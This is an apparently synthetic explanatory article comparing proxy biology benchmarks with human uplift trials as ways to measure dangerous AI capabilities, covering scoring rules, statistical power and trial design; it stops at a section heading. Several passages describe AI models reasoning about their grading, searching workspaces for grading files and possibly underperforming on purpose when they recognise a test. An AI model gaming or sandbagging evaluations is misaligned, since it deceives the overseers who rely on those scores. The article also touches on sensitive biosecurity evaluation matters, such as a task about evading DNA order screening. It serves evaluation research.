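# When proxy benchmarks and human uplift trials disagree about dangerous AI capabilities

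## Two ways to measure dangerous help from AI

In 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a laboratory trial held in summer 2025. Novices who could use o3 and other leading models were not significantly more likely to complete the core steps of a virus-building procedure than novices who had only the internet.

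Both results bear on whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or manipulating people on a large scale. AI developers and governments now face this question with every powerful new model. (These models are large language models, or LLMs, the technology behind chatbots.) Researchers can't test this directly, because they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Even publishing a study of AI help with weapons development may risk breaking national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Researchers therefore use indirect measures. Some give the model questions or tasks and grade its answers. Others recruit people, let half of them use the model, and compare how the two halves do.

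### What each method measures

A *proxy benchmark* is a set of questions or tasks that testers give to a model alone, and its score stands in for how much the model could help a person do harm. The tasks range from multiple-choice questions about biological facts to multi-step projects in which the model uses software tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of AI developers, describes benchmarks as easy to repeat, usually automated, and comparable across models.

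*Uplift* is the improvement in people's performance that access to an AI model causes, compared with a stated baseline such as the internet alone. The choice of baseline can decide the result. A model that repeats what anyone can find with a search engine may score well on a benchmark and give no uplift at all. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express uplift as a ratio:

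U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

If 10 in 100 people finish a task with the internet, and 20 in 100 finish it when they also have the model, U is 2. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. When performance is measured as a success rate, U is the same as the *risk ratio* in medical statistics. When nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, though, one lucky success with the model could produce the same result. The ratio also doesn't show the starting success rate, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5.

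A *human uplift trial* randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI model and compares their results. Because assignment is random, the groups differ in talent and experience only by chance, so a large enough gap in results is evidence that the model made the difference. In a *desk trial* the participants produce text, such as answers or a plan, and in a *wet-lab trial* they do the laboratory work themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues also want the model to attempt the tasks alone, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the participants contributed anything or just copied the model's answer.

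Developers use both kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. This published policy is called a *safety framework*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which set capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework at the time set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both companies worded these thresholds in terms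 of uplift, but the evidence they can gather fastest before a release is a benchmark score.

### From a score to a harm

Getting from a test result to a claim about danger takes several inferences, one after another:

model's score → what a person achieves with the model → success at a whole harmful project → actual harm

A benchmark scores the model, while a human uplift trial measures what a person achieves with the model on tasks the trial's designers chose. Neither measures harm or success at a whole project. NTI, a non-profit security organisation, says in the plan for its *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk.

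A high benchmark score leads to uplift only if the person can draw out the ability it measures. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical vocabulary, so the model receives clearly stated problems. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not know what to ask, notice an error in the answer, or think of the follow-up question. People can also do things a model can't, such as physical work, so the score doesn't set an upper limit on what a person and a model can do together. Some harms require little human involvement. If a model can run a cyberattack by itself, an *agent-only test*, in which an AI agent carries out the whole task with little or no human help, measures the danger better than a trial with human participants would.

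A trial tests only part of what a whole project requires. The Frontier Model Forum divides the creation and use of a biological weapon into ideation, design, acquiring materials, building, release, and amplifying the effects. Hong and colleagues tested mostly building tasks. Their participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project.

When a project depends on several stages, help with individual stages can greatly raise the chance of overall success or leave it unchanged. An imaginary project with six independent stages, each with an even chance of success, succeeds about 1.6% of the time. A model that makes one stage certain doubles that figure to about 3%. A model that raises every stage from 50% to 75% brings it to about 18%, more than eleven times the starting point, even though a small trial of any single stage could easily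 miss the improvement. If one stage is impossible for the person, for example because no supplier will sell them the material, help with the other five makes no difference.

The step from a feasible project to actual harm depends on who is attempting it and what stands in their way. To infer a change in risk, NTI requires a threat model, which describes the attacker, the setting where they use the AI system, and the path to harm. It also requires evidence that the measured ability would remove or weaken a bottleneck on that path, or make the harm more severe. Higher scores on knowledge tests may add little to the risk if the attacker's real difficulty is getting materials or a laboratory. Only real incidents would let anyone observe this step. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds benchmarks, ranks incidents and near-misses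 as the strongest evidence. SecureBio expects even those to be hard to interpret, because the first offenders will most likely be people who could almost have managed without AI, and proving that the model made the difference would take long forensic work.

### Where the two agree and where they conflict

A trial is positive if people do significantly better with the model, and null if there is no significant difference. Either result can occur with a high or a low benchmark score, so there are four combinations.

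| | Trial positive | Trial null |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark high** | *Agreement.* The model has the ability and people can draw on it, at least for tasks like those in the trial. The rest of the harmful project remains untested. | *Conflict: high score, null trial.* The benchmark omits something the work requires; or users cannot draw out or judge the model's help; or the trial was too small to detect a real gain. |
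| **Benchmark low** | *Conflict: low score, positive trial.* The testers did not bring out the model's full ability; or the benchmark covers the wrong skill; or person and model together manage what neither can alone; or the gain is a fluke. | *Agreement.* The model probably lacks the ability, provided that the testers brought out its best performance and the trial was large enough. Both tests could still miss the same thing. |

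In 2025, biology produced a conflict between a high benchmark score and a null trial result. A null result does not establish that the model is useless, because the trial may have had low *statistical power*, the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues later calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Under Bayesian reasoning, how far a null result should lower an estimate of the danger depends on how likely the same result would have been if the model did help.

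*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found from transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models that the models often gave wrong advice on which DNA fragments to assemble. Choosing the fragments takes no hands-on skill. Some observers had taken the null result as confirmation that the barrier was hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply, but part of the gap between the test scores and the trial result came from errors by models that had beaten the experts on a test. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a trial with newer models might well produce a different result.

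A low score with a positive trial is harder to find, and such cases may be under-reported. A developer whose model does badly on a cheap test has little reason to pay for an expensive one, so nobody would learn that the cheap test was wrong. The cheap test could understate the danger for several reasons. SecureBio regards benchmark scores as typically lower bounds, because better *elicitation* (the work of getting a model to show its full ability) can raise them through better prompts, added tools or further training. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Finally, the person and the model may complement each other, which Vaccaro and colleagues measure by dividing the pair's performance by that of the better partner working alone. If a person succeeds 20% of the time, the model 30%, and the two together 50%, uplift is 2.5 and this second ratio is about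 1.7. The pair does better than either alone, so the model's own score would have understated the danger.

A benchmark and a human trial may agree partly because they use the same questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a desk trial, novices with AI models answered about four times as accurately as novices without them. But the tasks were themselves questions from benchmarks, including the virology test. The trial shows that novices can pass on a good share of the model's knowledge, but it leaves open whether the trial result or the benchmark scores carry over to laboratory work.

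When a benchmark and an uplift trial both give low results, a developer has the best available grounds for ruling out the danger. This used to be common. Luca Righetti of METR, a senior researcher on the laboratory trial, points out that until recently companies could rely on biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts, but models now beat the experts on most of them.

### Cost and time

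The published figures only partly support the reputation of trials as expensive. Righetti puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million. Righetti estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of o3's result against the experts, and gives $2.9 million, more than the trial cost, for LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research tasks. SecureBio says that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that an adequately powered trial costs millions. LAB-Bench cost far more than SecureBio's range for benchmarks, though the virology test falls within it.

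Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what it took to build, although it can still be expensive when the model does a lot of computation before it answers. A trial needs new participants every time. Because most of the expense is fixed, organisers can save money by testing several models in one trial, but they then learn less precisely what each model contributes. Participants in the laboratory trial could switch freely among the models of three companies, so the result applies only to the models as a group.

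Righetti argues that being able to rerun a benchmark cheaply is worth less than it seems. If much of a benchmark's value comes from showing that models fall short of experts, that value ends when a model passes the experts, which often happens within months. A $0.4 million benchmark that stays useful for six months would then cost $0.8 million a year, closer to the price of an annual trial than the first comparison suggested. SecureBio is less worried about *saturation*, when models score too high for a benchmark to tell them apart. Benchmarks typically last a few generations of models, and as long as old and new benchmarks overlap, testers keep an unbroken series of measurements.

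The two methods differ more clearly in time than in cost. The trial's laboratory sessions took eight weeks, and the whole trial took a team of four more than a year. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and participants got access to one of them, GPT-5, with about two weeks left. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. That is quick by the standards of medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial studied a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint.

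When a model is released, the evidence about it is therefore nearly always a benchmark score, and the trial evidence comes from an older model. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks can still be trusted, provided that developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release. They can't do this for a model whose files anyone can download and keep. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a statistical model to past trials to forecast a new AI model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and reserving human trials for spot checks and for following up alarming forecasts.

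Either plan depends on inferring a person's performance from a model's score, and there is little research on that inference. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) describes a project that will test it with roughly 150 students in biology and related fields. Researchers will randomly assign the students to use either a frontier model or web search alone to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols. A partner company will then score each protocol and try to carry it out in the lab with harmless organisms, without knowing which group wrote it. The $3.4 million also funds research on removing risky knowledge from models, so it isn't the cost of the trial alone.

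## How question-based biology benchmarks work and where they mislead

The model o3 outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built. That percentage depends on many separate choices. Two other question sets, WMDP and ProtocolQA, reflect different choices and have different flaws.

### From a skill to a score

Much of what makes laboratory work succeed isn't in textbooks. When an experiment fails, a researcher shows the result to colleagues and asks what to change. SecureBio wanted to know whether a model could give the same help. In the benchmark described in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each question presents an experiment, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover virology methods that could be used for harmful as well as legitimate purposes. SecureBio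 excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

Sixty-eight virologists, with nearly six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing its author, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

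WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a simpler test made up of multiple-choice questions with four options each. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) started from threat models for biological, chemical and cyber attacks and wrote questions that an attacker might run into along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions. They are quick to run and need no human marker, but they mostly test whether a model recognises a fact.

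ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, tests troubleshooting as the VCT does, but its question writers put an error into a real laboratory protocol. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for the newer version, ProtocolQA2. A biologist changes a detail such as an incubation temperature so that the experiment would clearly fail, describes the failure, and asks the model to identify the error. The biologist knows the right answer because they introduced the error, whereas answers in the VCT rely on agreement among a few virologists.

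For the human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions that matched the specialties they had named, and they averaged only 22.1%. On the whole test, o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. The first model to beat the median expert came out in February 2024, well before the test was available. SecureBio had expected individual experts to be better at predicting what a few of their colleagues would agree on. It thinks the models did well because they were trained on scattered writings from across the field, which brings them closer to the field's consensus than any one expert.

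Whether a model passes can depend on which human baseline it is compared with. When OpenAI tested o1 and other models on multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how, all of them beat the median expert score of 57%, but none beat the 80% scored by the experts' consensus answers. Developers often omit the details readers need to judge such a comparison. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers report who the experts were, how they were encouraged to do their best, and how their test differed from the model's.

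The last choice is the scoring rule. In the multiple-choice form of the VCT, a question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must pick every true statement and no false one. It gets no partial credit. A guesser has one chance in 16 with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten, against one in four on WMDP. The rule also stretches small differences. If errors on separate statements were independent, then

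chance of answering correctly = (chance of judging one statement correctly)^(number of statements)

If a question has six statements and all six must be judged correctly, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right. At 87% per statement, the figure is about 43%. These figures are close to the scores of the experts and o3, respectively. The calculation is rough because real errors aren't independent, but it shows how a nine-point advantage per statement could about double a score. o3 did outperform the experts, but that doesn't mean it had twice as much knowledge.

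### Closer to the harm, harder to publish

The Frontier Model Forum sorts biology tests by what they cover. Scientific knowledge tests cover general facts and concepts. Scientific reasoning tests cover research skills, such as reviewing the literature or interpreting a graph. Hazardous biological knowledge tests cover the detailed know-how needed for a particular step in making a biological weapon, including how to troubleshoot that step. A separate category, automated processes, covers tests in which the model carries out steps itself.

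SecureBio's question sets range from general to hazardous topics. Its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory uses. The VCT covers virology with possible harmful uses. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work on viruses that biosecurity experts identified as especially open to misuse. A model that does well on routine methods may only be a good assistant for ordinary biologists. High scores on the human pathogen test are more worrying because the questions are about the agents an attacker might choose.

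A test that closely follows a harmful procedure is also a partial guide to it. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the dangerous kind. They also removed 122 biosecurity questions that contained sensitive information and used them as a private check. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers trained hazardous knowledge out of them. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the withheld ones, but weaker evidence about weapons capability, because both sets came from the same project and any flaw in the format would affect both.

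Keeping a whole test private avoids the problem, but then outsiders can't check the questions. SecureBio thinks sharing the questions with independent auditors helps a little. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give the sensitive details to a body such as a government AI security institute and publish that body's statement with the results.

### Scores that are too low

A model can lose marks for reasons that have nothing to do with biology. Reflection AI, which makes an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), found an example when it ran several of SecureBio's tests on 13 such models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On the three multiple-choice sets, the instructions showed the answer format with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, so the marking software treated clear selections as missing.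 Reflection AI noticed and removed the symbol before marking. A tester who had not read the outputs would have mistaken the formatting problem for poor knowledge of virology.

Weak elicitation causes larger losses, for example when testers give the model less to work with than a real user would. Reflection AI gave the models no tools and a single turn to answer on the question sets. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) found that tools such as web search raised the ProtocolQA2 scores of every model family it compared. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models then did badly on questions about it but could still use the same information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. So a low score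 on a test without tools doesn't show that a model is useless to someone with an internet connection.

Refusals also lower scores, especially on questions closer to the harm. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and compared it with earlier models, including Anthropic's Opus 4, which had refused more than 90% of the human pathogen questions. If refusals count as errors, such a model can't score above 10%, however capable it is. SecureBio therefore also calculates a score from only the questions a model answers, and Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on that measure. This score can also mislead, because the questions a model answers may be easier than the ones it refuses.

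A better remedy is to test a version of the model without refusal training, which only the developer can provide. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task, from a set of agent-only tests, that involves getting past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI meant to release refused the task, while the version without refusal training set a new record on it.

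A model that recognises a test and deliberately answers badly would be much harder to catch than one that openly refuses. Models do think about how they will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about its grading before it answers. Reflection AI saw several open-weight models speculate about the grader during a DNA design task, and some searched their workspace for grading files. They found nothing useful, and models that barely mentioned grading did just as well. This behaviour looks like an attempt to score higher, but a model could use the same awareness to score lower. Developers also have a motive to prefer a low score when a high one would require costly safeguards.

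### Scores that are too high

If a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can recall the answers without understanding them. WMDP is public so that other researchers can use it, which also makes leaks more likely. The usual precautions are to keep some questions private and to put a unique piece of text, called a canary string, in the published files to help developers find leaked copies.

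Multiple-choice options can also give the answer away. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 25% by chance. Options such as "all of the above" are right most of the time. The researchers also tested a small Google model with the options in all 24 possible orders. It got 172 questions right in every order, and it still got 39 of those right in every order when the researchers removed the question and left only the options.

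O'Brien and colleagues ran a larger check of this kind, in which three models correctly answered 405 of the WMDP-Bio questions, almost a third, from the answer options alone. If the options give away the answers to all 405, a model that knew no biology could get those right, guess a quarter of the other 868 correctly, and score about 49%. A score of 50% on the full set would then be almost no evidence that a model knows biology. O'Brien and colleagues use the 868 remaining questions as a more robust version of the test.

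The true number of giveaways is probably lower, because a model may infer the question from the four options and then answer it from real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, tries to distinguish this from a shortcut. It has models answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. It flags a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. The VCT's scoring rule gives some protection against shortcuts, because spotting one obviously true statement doesn't show whether the others are true.

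Open-ended questions remove the answer options. Laurent and colleagues rebuilt LAB-Bench largely with such questions, and the same models scored between 26 and 46 percentage points lower on the new version. Some of that drop must come from harder material, such as the longer and more complicated protocols in ProtocolQA2. Even so, the drop suggests that the earlier scores overstated how well models would do in realistic conditions. OpenAI had already rewritten ProtocolQA with open-ended questions for its o3 model, and was still reporting results on that version in May 2026.

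### Questions a novice could not ask

A benchmark free of all these errors could still mislead if it has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its makers want to know. Here, they want to know how much a model would help a person do harm.

Novices may not know what to ask, and the VCT doesn't test whether they do. An expert has already picked out the observations that matter and, in the multiple-choice form, listed the possible explanations. Novices do well when they answer benchmark questions with AI, but they don't have to come up with the questions themselves. The VCT also measures only a single exchange, as a SecureBio researcher points out in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025). Real help takes many exchanges, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

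SecureBio replies that a novice can learn enough from tutorials, manuals and the models themselves to reach the point where only an expert could help, and that the VCT covers the problems at that point. I think this is true of a patient novice who knows when they are stuck.

This argument is less convincing for someone who never notices the mistake, or who gets bad advice at a step the test leaves out. In the 2025 laboratory trial, models often misled participants about which DNA fragments to assemble. The VCT excludes general molecular biology, so a high score on it may have been poor evidence about that step. SecureBio tests fragment design separately, in an agent-only test. Reflection AI reports that by November 2026, three open-weight models passed that test on every attempt.

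After finishing the VCT, SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had contributed to it whether a model that did this well would speed up their work. Almost all of them expected large gains, though none was using such models in the laboratory at the time. Their answers support using the test to measure how much a model could help experts, but they don't show whether it would help novices.

Some newer benchmarks take their tasks from real use. *K-Bench* (2026) draws on requests that scientists sent to an AI agent, and it describes a related test, BenchBench-Protocol, whose makers started from edits that scientists had made to published protocols. These tasks rarely have one clear answer, so marking them takes more judgement. They also come from scientists. A benchmark built from novices' requests, with the vague descriptions and missing details left in, would be closer to the situation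 that worries developers.

### Which tests still separate the models

No model scores near 100% on the VCT, but comparing models with experts can no longer show improvement at the top. In April 2026, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Later models can still score higher, but nobody knows how much higher. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and if the models are right about some of these, a perfect virologist would score below 100%.

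Once a benchmark is saturated, every new model scores in the same narrow range, so the score can't show that one is more dangerous than the last. This is true whether the benchmark had overstated or understated the models' abilities.

The table compares the best result among Reflection AI's 13 open-weight models, from November 2026, with the June result for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the closed-model column probably understates the current frontier. World-Class Biology is a set of 96 open-ended questions on rare specialist knowledge.

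| Test | Expert reference | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21.1% (text-only questions) | 56.4% (text-only questions) | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | median below 33% | 59.3% | about 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | median below 31% | 61% | no figure; GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% |
| World-Class Biology | mean below 14% | 47.9% | 68% |

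The two virology figures aren't strictly comparable, because Reflection AI used only the 107 text questions from a revised version of the test. On molecular biology, the best open-weight model and GPT-5.6 Sol are level. On the 100-question human pathogen test, the top five open-weight models are within one percentage point, or one question, of each other. The standard error of a 60% score on that test is about five points, so their ranking means very little.

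World-Class Biology still separates the models. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the best open-weight model by 20 points, a gap too large to be chance, although different graders marked the two sets of results. Smaller gaps need more care, because a change in the model version or the test conditions can apparently move a score by several points. In SecureBio's June report, GPT-5.5 scored near 59%, about nine points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, while its pre-release version had scored 53.2% in April.

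Models still score well below the maximum on other open-ended tests. The best system in the comparison of protocol-writing agents scored 63% on ProtocolQA2, compared with 94% on LAB-Bench's older questions about DNA and protein sequences. The top three systems on ProtocolQA2 were only about four points apart. Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's best model had failed 63.9% of LifeSciBench, a new test whose questions the company keeps private.

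World-Class Biology separates the leading models most clearly, but it tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, so a higher score is mainly evidence of what a model could do for a trained biologist. The capability thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for novices and people with basic technical training depend on more ordinary help, and the leading models now score about the same on tests of that help.

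## How a human uplift trial works and what it can miss

To find out whether ordinary people can use a model's help, researchers have to watch people work with and without it. Whom they recruit, what they allow and how they score the results can each change the answer. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates most of these choices, because its organisers published the design in detail.

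### From a threat to a result

The design of an uplift trial starts from a threat model. Hong and colleagues considered a novice who tries, without a teacher, to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They chose whom to recruit, what help to allow and which tasks to set based on that threat model. A trial of trained microbiologists would need harder tasks and might well give a different result.

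Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins. Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston for adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of the 153 who took part, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many had a head start over a complete beginner. For the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited its own employees. The number of people matters more than the number of answers they give. In the desk trial *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten people from non-science backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, and ten others might have done much better or worse.

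Researchers must next decide what the comparison group may use. In the Boston trial, this group, the internet *arm*, had search engines, online textbooks, scientific databases and YouTube. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages. Participants could read discussion forums but not post, and they had no email or messaging. The AI arm worked under the same rules but could also use the models.

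All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which arm they were in, so the course could not explain a difference between the arms. An independent statistician then assigned them at random, using a public source of random numbers so nobody could tamper with the list. The two arms worked in separate rooms.

The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions. One goal was to keep human cells alive through three rounds of transfer to fresh dishes, with at least 85% of the cells living after the last two. Participants had to find a method and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked.

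Participants inevitably knew whether they had access to AI, but the people scoring their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under a code, and two couriers with no part in the scoring mixed the samples from both arms before handing them over. This prevented scorers from favouring either arm.

Researchers can also bias a result by choosing what to count after seeing the data. To prevent this, they *pre-register* the trial by publishing in advance which outcome will decide it. Hong and colleagues registered completion of three core tasks as this main outcome, or *endpoint*. They later replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers of successes. After the sessions ended, they also cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received only small volumes of DNA. They made both changes before learning who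 had used AI, so they could not have picked them to favour one arm.

In the main analysis, the researchers kept all participants in their assigned arms and counted the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Leaving such people out can exaggerate uplift if weaker participants give up more often in the AI arm. In this trial the losses were nearly equal, with 13 from the AI arm and 12 from the internet arm.

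### What 75 people per arm can detect

Because the risk ratio doesn't show the starting rate, analysts also report the *risk difference*, which is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, adds many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

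Either figure should be reported with a *confidence interval*, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The table shows two invented results from trials with 75 people per arm, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
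| Success without AI | 15 of 75 (20%) | 4 of 75 (5%) |
| Success with AI | 30 of 75 (40%) | 8 of 75 (11%) |
| Risk ratio | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.4) | 2.0 (0.6 to 6.4) |
| Risk difference | 20 points (6 to 34) | 5 points (−3 to 14) |

Success doubled in both cases, but on the harder task the data are compatible with both AI making people perform worse and a sixfold improvement.

Researchers can estimate this problem before a trial begins by calculating its power. Suppose they use a one-sided 5% test, which means that they look only for an improvement and accept a 5% chance of announcing one when AI makes no difference. The observed gap between the arms varies by chance from one trial to the next, and its typical variation is the standard error:

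standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and n is the number of people per arm. If AI raises success from 20% to 40%, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points. The observed gap is significant when it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 12 points. Because the true gap is 20 points, about 86% of such trials would find a significant gap.

If AI instead raises success from 5% to 10%, the standard error is 4.3 points, and the observed gap has to exceed 7 points to be statistically significant. The true gap is 5 points, so power is only about 32%. Every trial that reached significance would overstate the gain, because it would report at least 7 points. Raising power to 90% would take about 470 people per arm.

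Hong and colleagues planned for something close to the easier task. From pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish the core tasks, and calculated that 75 people per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. In both arms, far fewer people finished than expected. The researchers also recorded how far each participant got through the steps of the tasks. This gives more data when few people finish, but getting further is weaker evidence of danger than finishing.

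Methodologists disagree about how strict the test should be. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommend a 0.5% significance threshold for new claims about the effects of AI, because a false finding in a young field can mislead later work. In the invented trials, a one-sided test at that level would cut power from 86% to about 56% on the easier task, and from 32% to about 8% on the harder one. Vaccaro and colleagues give priority to avoiding missed effects in safety research, because overlooking a real danger does more harm than a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement.

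For a trial meant to catch dangerous models, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, but what a trial can detect depends heavily on the starting rate. With 75 people per arm, a trial would nearly always detect a fivefold rise from 5% to 25%, but more often than not it would miss a fivefold rise from 1% to 5%. Many trials are much smaller, and four of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list don't report the number of participants.

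When nobody succeeds, statisticians use the *rule of three*: if there are no successes among n people, the upper 95% limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. For 75 people this is 4%. The rule comes from asking how high the true rate p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no successes:

(1 − p)^75 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.9%

If nobody in the AI arm succeeds, the result is therefore still compatible with a success rate of 4%, or 40 out of 1,000 similar people. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 1% would take 300 people with no successes. If nobody succeeds in the internet arm either, the trial gives almost no information about the risk ratio, because the true rates could be 0.1% and 3%.

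### Flaws that hide uplift

A larger trial reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct a flawed design. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift trials and similar studies. (RCTs are randomised controlled trials.) The studies discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company. The interviews are good evidence of what goes wrong, but they don't show how often those problems change a result.

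One common worry was that the comparison group would use AI anyway. Most people can open a chatbot, whereas people in a drug trial who don't receive the drug usually can't get it elsewhere. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the internet arm secretly uses it. The internet arm's success rate rises to 25%, the measured risk ratio drops from 2 to 1.6, and statistical power falls from 86% to about 63%. The same happens if people in the AI arm pass on what they have learned to the internet arm. In the Boston trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

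Interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules for the two arms. They also suggested an "amnesty" after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty, so that researchers can exclude their data. Large rewards for success make cheating more tempting, though they may also make participants work more like a determined attacker.

A trial can also miss uplift because participants use the model badly. One interviewee expected people who had never used generative AI to gain little from it, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. In the Boston trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, despite the training. Longer training would help. So would testing participants' AI skill beforehand and balancing it between the arms, because a chance imbalance could skew the result in either direction.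 Even a well-run trial with today's users may understate what people will do with the same model once they have more practice.

Some of the people who gain most from AI may refuse to join a trial. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that this probably biased its estimate of the speed-up downwards. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join.

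Safety refusals also hide uplift. If the model refuses a request, the trial measures the model and its safeguards together. This is useful for judging a released product, but it understates the danger if an attacker can get around the safeguards or remove them from a downloaded model. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests.

Models can also change during a trial without the researchers knowing. One interviewee found that what seemed to be the same model had begun to refuse more often, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. An update like this hides uplift that the original model would have given, while one that makes the model more capable inflates the measured uplift. If everyone in the AI arm gets the update at once, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but it measures an average over two versions.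 If only some of them get it, participants in the same arm receive different treatments. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal that developers guarantee access to a fixed, labelled version until the trial ends.

### Flaws that exaggerate uplift

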